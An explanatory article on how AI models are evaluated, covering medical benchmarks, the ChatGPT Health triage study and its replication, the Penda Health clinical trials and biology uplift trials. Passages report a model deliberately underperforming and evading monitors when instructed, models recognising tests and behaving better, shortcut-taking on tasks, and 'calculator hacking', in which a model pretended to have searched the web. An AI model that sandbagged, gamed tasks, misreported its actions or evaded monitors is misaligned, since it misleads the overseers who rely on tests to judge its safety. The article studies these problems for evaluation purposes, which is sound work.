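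Reporting emergencies separately would show the difference, but 10 cases are too few to measure it precisely. The interval for B, which answered five of the 10 correctly, runs from about 24% to 76%, and the interval for A, which answered all 10 correctly, runs from about 72% to 100%. Adding more ordinary questions would narrow the overall interval but give a regulator little information about emergencies.

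### What a score can support

Benchmarks are good at ruling out incapable models. If a model often fails to convert milligrams to micrograms, it can be rejected for insulin dosing without a clinical trial. Passing a benchmark doesn't establish that a model is fit for the role, because it could get every calculation right and still use an outdated weight from the patient's record. Even a low score justifies rejection only if the tester set the model up properly, as the ARC Prize results show.

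Benchmarks are also useful for comparing versions of a model, particularly if both versions answer the same questions. Suppose an old version gets 930 out of 1,000 right and a new one gets 950. If they answered different questions, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would be about 2 percentage points plus or minus 2.1, so the improvement might be chance. But if they answered the same questions, and the new version corrected 30 of the old one's mistakes and made 10 new ones, the interval would be about 2 points plus or minus 1.2, which is good evidence of progress.

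The 10 new mistakes deserve more attention than the improvement in the average. They are regressions, meaning failures on tasks that an earlier version could do. If they all involve drug doses for children, a hospital may prefer to keep the old version.

Developers already combine these comparisons with other evidence. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports benchmark results alongside physicians' ratings of 3,500 responses. The physicians also favoured the newer model, so the gain is less likely to be an accident of one test's rubrics.

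### When a high score is evidence of danger

Developers also test for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and a high score on these tests is evidence of hazard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement presents a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, as an achievement. Its system card treats the same model's cyber skills as a reason for stronger protections, because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A perfect score also sets no upper limit on the hazard, since the model might have solved harder tasks if the test had included them.

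Contamination or a generous grader can inflate a model's score on a medical test and make an unsafe product look safe. In a test for dangerous capabilities, false reassurance comes instead from a score that is too low, which can happen if the tester used a weak prompt or inadequate tools, or stopped the model too early.

Too few attempts in testing can also make a capable model look harmless. An attacker may need to succeed only once, and a model that succeeds at an attack 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

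Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards stopped some test prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5. Testers got a refusal if they used Anthropic's programming interface and an older model's answer if they used the company's own apps. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable when a hospital wants to know what its staff will experience, but it would be misleading in a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker might get around the safeguards and reach the full model. A low score is good evidence of low capability only if the tester removed the safeguards and gave the model good tools, enough time and many attempts.

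For a score to reflect a model's ability, the model must also have tried. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, the model was able to evade the company's monitors. This shows that the model can hide deliberate underperformance, but doesn't establish that it does so unprompted. Even so, a low score from a model with that ability is weak evidence of safety unless testers have an independent way to tell that it was doing its best.

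## What does simulated use add?

A benchmark usually scores a single reply to a fixed prompt. Simulated use also lets testers see a model's questions, its responses to the answers and its use of tools. But every simulation leaves out some part of real use, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

Each form of simulation adds something different:

- Written cases describe a situation in full. Testers can change one detail at a time and see whether the model's advice changes.
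- Trained actors give some information only when asked, which shows whether the model asks the right questions.
- Model-played patients let testers run thousands of conversations.
- Mock working environments show what the model does as well as what it writes.

### The ChatGPT Health triage study

A dispute over one set of written cases shows how much a simulation's result can depend on its design. In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three doctors sorted the cases into four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the cases, the doctors accepted either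 of two neighbouring levels.

The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the chatbot. The prompt told the chatbot to rely only on the message, pick one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to pick a letter even when it would normally ask a question.

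In emergencies with a single correct level of urgency, 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) recommended care that was not urgent enough, an error known as under-triage. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an AAFP article for family doctors, reported this as 52% of "true emergencies". All 64 responses came from four cases. Two described the same asthma attack, one with measurements such as oxygen levels and one without. The other two described a single episode of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, also with and without measurements. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

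Sixteen versions of one case reveal much less about emergencies than 16 different cases would. A standard correction for this gives an effective sample size of

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of responses, m is the number per case, and ρ measures how similar the responses to the same case are. The published counts give a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 responses are worth roughly six independent ones. A reviewer made a similar point in Ramaswamy's published exchange with the journal's referees: if the variations barely affect the output, the researchers have not really tested the model 960 times.

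In response to the reviewers, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The researchers concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. That is plausible, but two illnesses are too few to establish it.

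An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the format, telling Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and that a single recommendation from a single prompt does not reflect normal use. The researchers had argued that the true error rate was probably higher because their tidy, complete cases were easier than real messages. The cases were harder in one respect, though, because the chatbot could not ask for missing information.

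### The same cases in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the 60 released cases on six other models, using only the basic version of each case, without the added remarks or obstacles to care. It compared the original prompt with three alternatives, which changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. An independent doctor checked that the reworded messages kept the same facts and urgency.

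| Message and answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

When messages were worded as a patient might write them and the models could answer freely, overall accuracy was slightly lower than with the original prompt, and the models under-triaged the emergency cases three times as often.

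However, the free-text errors were milder than the word "under-triage" suggests. All fell in the 24–48-hour category. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. This advice counted as too slow because the two models acting as graders were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it.

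Across all the cases, the next step in 60% of free-text answers depended on information the model did not have. A test that stops after one reply can't show what the model would have done with that information. The model also wrote a new response for each format, so the comparison can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

The largest format effect came from an earlier experiment on 17 scenarios that the team had written with the help of language models. In an asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in four runs when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Patient-style messages also raised average accuracy across the 17 scenarios by 6.4 percentage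 points, which led the team to argue that natural interaction improves triage. The team no longer defends this as a general claim after finding the opposite result on the original cases.

### What survives of each paper

Ramaswamy's team found a repeated failure that the answer format alone cannot explain, although they did not establish that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. In the asthma case with measurements, the patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and their oxygen level and peak flow were low. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of 16 versions of this case, including the basic one. Given the same basic version and prompt, the six models in the replication recommended emergency care in all 12 runs.

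ChatGPT Health may have done worse because of its instructions or because it ran on a weaker model. The researchers' log lists the model as a version of GPT-5 mini, whereas the replication used larger models. The asthma responses also may not all have been errors. The three original doctors agreed closely and cited guidelines, but the doctor who audited the replication did not think the asthma cases clearly required an emergency department.

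Two of the original study's other findings remain untested. The chatbot's advice changed in 13.3% of borderline responses with remarks that might sway it, compared with 3.3% without them. The chatbot was also inconsistent about showing a message with crisis resources to people who mentioned suicidal thoughts. In one case, where the person had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 with them.

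The replication's main finding, that the answer format can greatly change a measured error rate, also stands. But Fraile Navarro's team did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so their results do not rule out problems with it. Neither OpenAI nor Ramaswamy's team appears to have published a reply to the replication.

Tests of other models also found under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. A model's stated confidence gives little warning of these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

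### Actors and model-played patients

Fraile Navarro's team want future tests to let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers. A trained actor can also answer unexpected questions while keeping to the same medical history.

The best-known actor-based tests involve AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues had actors present 159 scenarios by text chat to both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors. The order was random, and the actors did not know which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. In another 105 scenarios, a later version that could interpret skin photographs and heart tracings also outperformed primary care doctors on most measures.

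These tests show that a model can take a history and use what it learns. But the doctors were not used to consulting by text, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The actors were also not ill or frightened, and had no decisions to make about their own care.

Patients played by a model cost far less than actors, but they tend to be too polite and orderly. They answer the question asked, stay on the subject and rarely lose patience. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real patients describe sensations indirectly, confuse one symptom with another and dwell on irrelevant concerns. A test with cooperative patients can therefore miss the tested model's failure to notice that it has misunderstood someone. Testers can instruct the simulated patient to be vague or irritable, but they are choosing how common such behaviour is in the test.

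In one study, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through written medical scenarios, some with a chatbot's help. The models gave accurate advice on their own but did much worse when people supplied the information, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, an interview from UCSF CODEX, a centre that studies diagnosis. Some participants left out details or misread the reply, and some models focused too narrowly on a single term. Tests with simulated participants did not predict these failures.

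### Mock working environments

If a model can take actions, those actions need to be tested. In a simulated work environment, it can place orders, search records or, in security tests, attack an imitation computer network without real consequences.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulated environment for testing customer-service agents. Tools that only looked up information could remain live, while tools that changed something returned made-up results in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration.

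The environment could not show what would happen in the systems behind the tools, such as delays or lasting changes to records. A simulation used to test a model that renews prescriptions could have the same limitation. The model might pass every simulated case but order a drug twice when the real pharmacy system is slow to confirm the first order.

### How models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The three main ways to measure it are asking the model directly, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, and looking for signs of recognition in its internal calculations. Counting written remarks gives only a minimum estimate, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

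*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the direct approach on 12 models. Each model read transcripts from tests and from real use, and answered up to five questions about which kind each one was. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The researchers calculated the probability that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. This probability ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

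However, a different mix of transcripts could change how the models rank, because every model rated real conversations as more natural when a Claude model had written the replies.

Conventional tests can be much easier for a model to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. It labelled 98.9–100% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. In its reasoning, it often mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

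### How much recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without acting any differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. If behaviour does change, the test result could be too favourable because the model behaves well when it detects testers, or too unfavourable because it behaves badly when it detects that nothing real is at stake.

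The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in the models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. In other work, altering such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

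A newer model showed a larger change in one small experiment. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to take improper shortcuts. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

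Developers' own reports leave it unclear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, although the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier ones. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found strong signs inside the model that this awareness had shaped a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company does not report whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much.

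Even a moderate difference in how a model behaves when it classifies a conversation as a test could make the results very misleading. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice in 5% of conversations it classifies as tests and 30% of the rest. If it correctly identifies 90% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, testers will measure an unsafe rate of 7.5%, while the rate in real use will be about 29%.

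Some evaluators have responded by declining to rely on their results. Anthropic decided not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator more recently declined, for the same reason, to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends.

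### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by taking them from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave once released. After release, the developer can test this forecast by running the same checks on real conversations.

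The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to its rate for real use than its rate for conventional tests. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On the subset where replay could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

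Replay was less good at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on the researchers' main statistical test than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live product.

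Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a third model could no longer reliably tell simulated work from real work.

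A replayed conversation contains the user's answers to the old model's questions, so if the new model would have asked about chest pain three messages earlier, replay can't show what the user would have replied. The conversations also come from past users, so they may not reflect what people will ask once a model can do something new. A million conversations will probably not include a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

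The study covered prohibited content and behaviour such as deceiving users, not medical mistakes. A company could replay health conversations in the same way, which would avoid the artificial wording in the triage dispute. But doctors would still have to judge the replies, and many past conversations would lack the facts needed to tell whether the advice was right.

### What a failure or a pass is worth

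Testers can follow up on a failure found in a simulation. OpenAI could run the asthma case again in free text, let the chatbot ask questions, ask more doctors how urgent the case is, and look for similar conversations in its records. These checks might show that the prompt caused the failure, or they might point to a problem that affects real patients. The failure rate in the simulation would still not indicate the rate in real use unless the simulated cases resembled what users ask.

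A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it covers only the situations the testers thought to include. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses to the textbook emergencies. A tester who used only those cases would have missed that it told the asthma patient to see a doctor within a day or two in 28 of 32 responses.

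## What have prospective trials found?

A prospective trial can show how clinicians and patients respond to a model's advice when the illness is real, which a simulation cannot. The fullest evidence comes from a chain of clinics in Kenya, where two studies of the same tool had results that seem to conflict.

### What a trial compares

If clinicians choose whether to use an AI tool, the most careful ones may adopt it first, and their patients might have done better anyway. Random assignment prevents this because the groups with and without the tool tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody has measured.

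Clinicians who learn something from a tool still know it when they treat the next patient, even if that patient is in the control group. Researchers therefore often use cluster randomisation, assigning each clinician or clinic, with all their patients, to one group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so this design needs more patients than randomising them individually.

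Blinding means keeping people unaware of who has the tool. Clinicians will notice alerts on their screens, but researchers can still blind the patients and the people who judge the results.

Many trials measure a surrogate outcome, such as doctors' ratings of medical notes, because it is quicker to collect than evidence about patients' health. A surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves the outcome it stands for.

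A trial also tests a whole workflow. For a tool that checks a clinician's work, the benefit per patient is roughly

m × d × a × h

where m is the probability that the clinician makes a mistake, d is the probability that the model detects it, a is the probability that the clinician then corrects it, and h is how much the correction lowers the patient's risk of a bad outcome. Any harm from wrong alerts has to be subtracted. Only d describes the model. If m is 30%, d is 60%, a is 50% and h is three percentage points, the tool prevents 2.7 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. A model that detected every mistake would prevent only 4.5.

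### Penda's 2025 rollout

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a general model, at key points in the visit. The clinician then sees a green, yellow or red signal and must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

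Penda's clinics had tested such a system on a smaller scale. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 records from 2024. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, then studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The paper's breakdown by group adds up to 39,579.) Penda in effect gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic, so the design was close to a cluster-randomised trial, though Korom and colleagues call it a quality-improvement study.

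A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the last seven weeks, the main study period, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% |

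In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created this one. A consistent bias would be more serious, and the notes may have introduced one. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so raters may have credited them for care that their colleagues also gave but did not write down. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes, it found a larger fall in treatment errors (21.5%), possibly because clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.1 and the model behind the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

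The study found no clear effect on how patients felt. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but only about 39% of patients responded. Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Patients who received a drug that raters considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate drugs (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

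The workflow mattered a great deal. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the other group.

Penda could measure that second figure because the tool ran as a shadow deployment, with its alerts hidden, for clinicians without access. Hiding the alerts also carried a risk for patients. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had recommended oxygen, though it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's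 advice had caused harm.

### The 2026 trial

Four days after the rollout study ended, a trial of patients' outcomes began at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it.

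The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death. The patients, the researchers who phoned them, and the family doctors who decided which events counted did not know which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The estimate favours the tool, but the interval includes no effect and slight harm. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

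The raw rates and the adjusted estimate point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another supplied 90 with it and 585 without. In a hypothetical example with two clinics, the tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at clinic A and from 1% to 0.5% at clinic B. If the tool group has 800 patients at A and 200 at B, and the control group has the reverse, the raw failure rates are 2.5% with the tool and 1.6% without it, so the tool looks harmful even though it helps at both clinics.

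The tool again improved the notes. Among 2,000 visits that the doctors reviewed, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis (interval 1.28–2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25–2.34). But the trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

The doctors also checked the advice in 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and disregarded it in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the doctors thought the clinician's decision on how far to follow the advice was unjustified.

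Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. The paper calls the tool safe, but the evidence better supports its warnings that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that finding no difference does not show equal safety.

### Why the two results are compatible

The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The error reductions in the 2025 study imply a much smaller effect. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that fall would take more than 130,000 patients, according to a standard calculation using the trial's own assumptions about power and clustering.

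Agweyu and colleagues cite a similar estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would require more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial. Epocrates, a medical reference service, suggests that future trials may need composite or process measures instead. Treatment failure is already a composite, and process measures raise the problem of surrogates again.

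The true effect on patients may be smaller still, because many errors have no visible consequence within two weeks. The 2025 figures imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most minor infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, and the harm from untreated high blood pressure takes years to appear.

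The workflows also differed. Penda coached clinicians to respond to alerts during the 2025 study, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from the tool during the rollout, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The 2025 study justifies the claim that the tool improves documented care in clinics like Penda's, and it was a good reason to run a trial. The 2026 trial does not show that the tool makes patients healthier, but it does make a large average harm unlikely. Since the model costs about four US cents per patient, Penda could reasonably keep using it while monitoring for rare harm. Neither study supports letting GPT-4o treat patients without a clinician. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researchers caution that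 the findings also need testing in richer countries, where care is already of a high standard.

### Do better notes mean better care?

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested feedback from a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, received the model's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined each patient independently and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

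The study randomised the order in which physicians saw the two versions, but it did not randomise patients. Physicians followed their own plans for every patient, so the study cannot show whether the feedback would have changed patients' health. A software error also put the unassisted plan first in the early visits, so the analysis of physicians' ratings covers only the later visits.

The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the feedback, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It slightly reduced missing medications but increased the number of useless tests from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Laboratory results showed that it did not help the workers test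 more of the patients who had malaria, anaemia or a urinary tract infection.

Academic doctors who read only the notes of 59 patients judged that the feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, again within the range of chance. The academic doctors had more training, so they may have recognised benefits that the physicians missed, particularly for high blood pressure. The 59 cases were also chosen partly for their extreme ratings. Even so, a study that relied only on notes could have reported a clear success where the physicians saw almost no benefit.

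The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Clinicians in Kenya, too, often made poor decisions about which advice to follow.

### When the patient is the user

AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, had outperformed primary care doctors in tests with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a Boston clinic. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and their doctor received the transcript. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints.

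A supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it for safety reasons. One hundred patients completed a chat, and no supervisor stopped one. Supervisors corrected or added to three chats by the researchers' count, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number as high as six. It also reports that doctors who read the transcript beforehand found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits.

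AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases analysed and ranked it first in 55. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy because no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 cases. The standard in those cases was a clinician's judgement, and the clinician may have read AMIE's list first. Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective.

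The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care. It does show that supervised use was feasible with selected patients, which is a reasonable basis for a larger trial. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces such a trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a randomised study in which 13,917 people each used one of five experimental chatbots to assess their symptoms. Despite the study's size, random assignment among the chatbots can show only which one does best, not whether any of them is better than the care people would otherwise get.

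The choice of comparison group matters in trials of mental health chatbots. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which symptoms fell more among users of a therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they don't have the chatbot yet, which can affect how they rate their own symptoms.

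The other trial, reported in Yesil (2026), *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, gave 400 pregnant women and new parents in the United States either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. After a year, the difference between the groups was 0.10 points for anxiety (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 points for depression (−1.05 to 0.59). The trials do not necessarily conflict, because Heinz and colleagues chose people with significant symptoms or a raised risk of an eating disorder and gave them a chatbot built for therapy. But a company could not use their result to support a general health chatbot for everyone.

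No model in these trials prescribed or ordered treatment on its own. Utah's prescription programme is closer to autonomous use, but its three phases do not include a randomised comparison.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task, including a dangerous one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants spent eight weeks on biology tasks involving skills with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The models' safety classifiers were off, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

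Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing novices' success or more than doubling it.

The trial had low statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

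Other measures suggested a modest benefit. An analysis devised after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks.

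Researchers can run an uplift study more cheaply on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written, multiple-choice and coding tasks. Such tasks can measure whether a model helps people find and use information, but they don't test manual skills, and a laboratory project may fail for lack of those.

Hong and colleagues' null result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success at tasks like these, but it does not show that the models gave no help. A developer claiming no meaningful uplift should state in advance the largest effect it would accept, then show that the whole interval falls below that limit. If the limit were a doubling, this trial would not support the claim.

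The result also applies only to novices with four hours of training in using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because newer models, better tools or more skilled users could all increase the effect.

### Are trials too slow for changing models?

Trials cost more than benchmarks, and the models they test are often out of date when the results appear. OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the trial of GPT-4o in Kenya was published in June 2026. In some trials, the models also changed partway through. AMIE's developers switched to a faster, smaller model after 50 chats, and participants in the biology trial gained access to new models as companies released them.

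Much of the delay in Kenya came after the trial. Enrolling the patients took 12 weeks, but the journal received the paper five months later and published it six months after that. A regulator that got the results directly could have acted on them much sooner.

A platform trial could also save time, because researchers can add a newly released model as another group without setting up a new trial. The clinics, outcome measures and control group stay the same as versions of the tool are added and removed. Researchers should compare each version with control patients from the same period, because seasonal illnesses and ordinary care change. Each version still needs enough patients, so a platform trial cannot precisely measure the effect of a model that is replaced every month.

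A hospital that already plans to introduce a tool in stages can run a cheaper trial by choosing at random who gets it first and comparing the groups using routine records. Penda did this in 2025, although the low response to its follow-up calls shows that routine data can be incomplete.

Evidence from an old version can also carry over to a new one. In the formula for a checking tool, m and h depend mainly on the clinicians and patients, so a new model does not change them much. Developers can measure d again on stored cases. The hardest part to predict is a, because clinicians may trust a better model more and follow its bad advice as well as its good advice. It would be reasonable to rely on an earlier trial under four conditions:

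- The new version has the same role, users, interface and permissions.
- On stored cases, including emergencies, it catches at least as many mistakes and makes no new kind of dangerous error.
- In a shadow deployment, it raises alerts about as often as the old version.
- After release, monitoring shows that clinicians still check its advice and respond to alerts about as well as they did in the trial.

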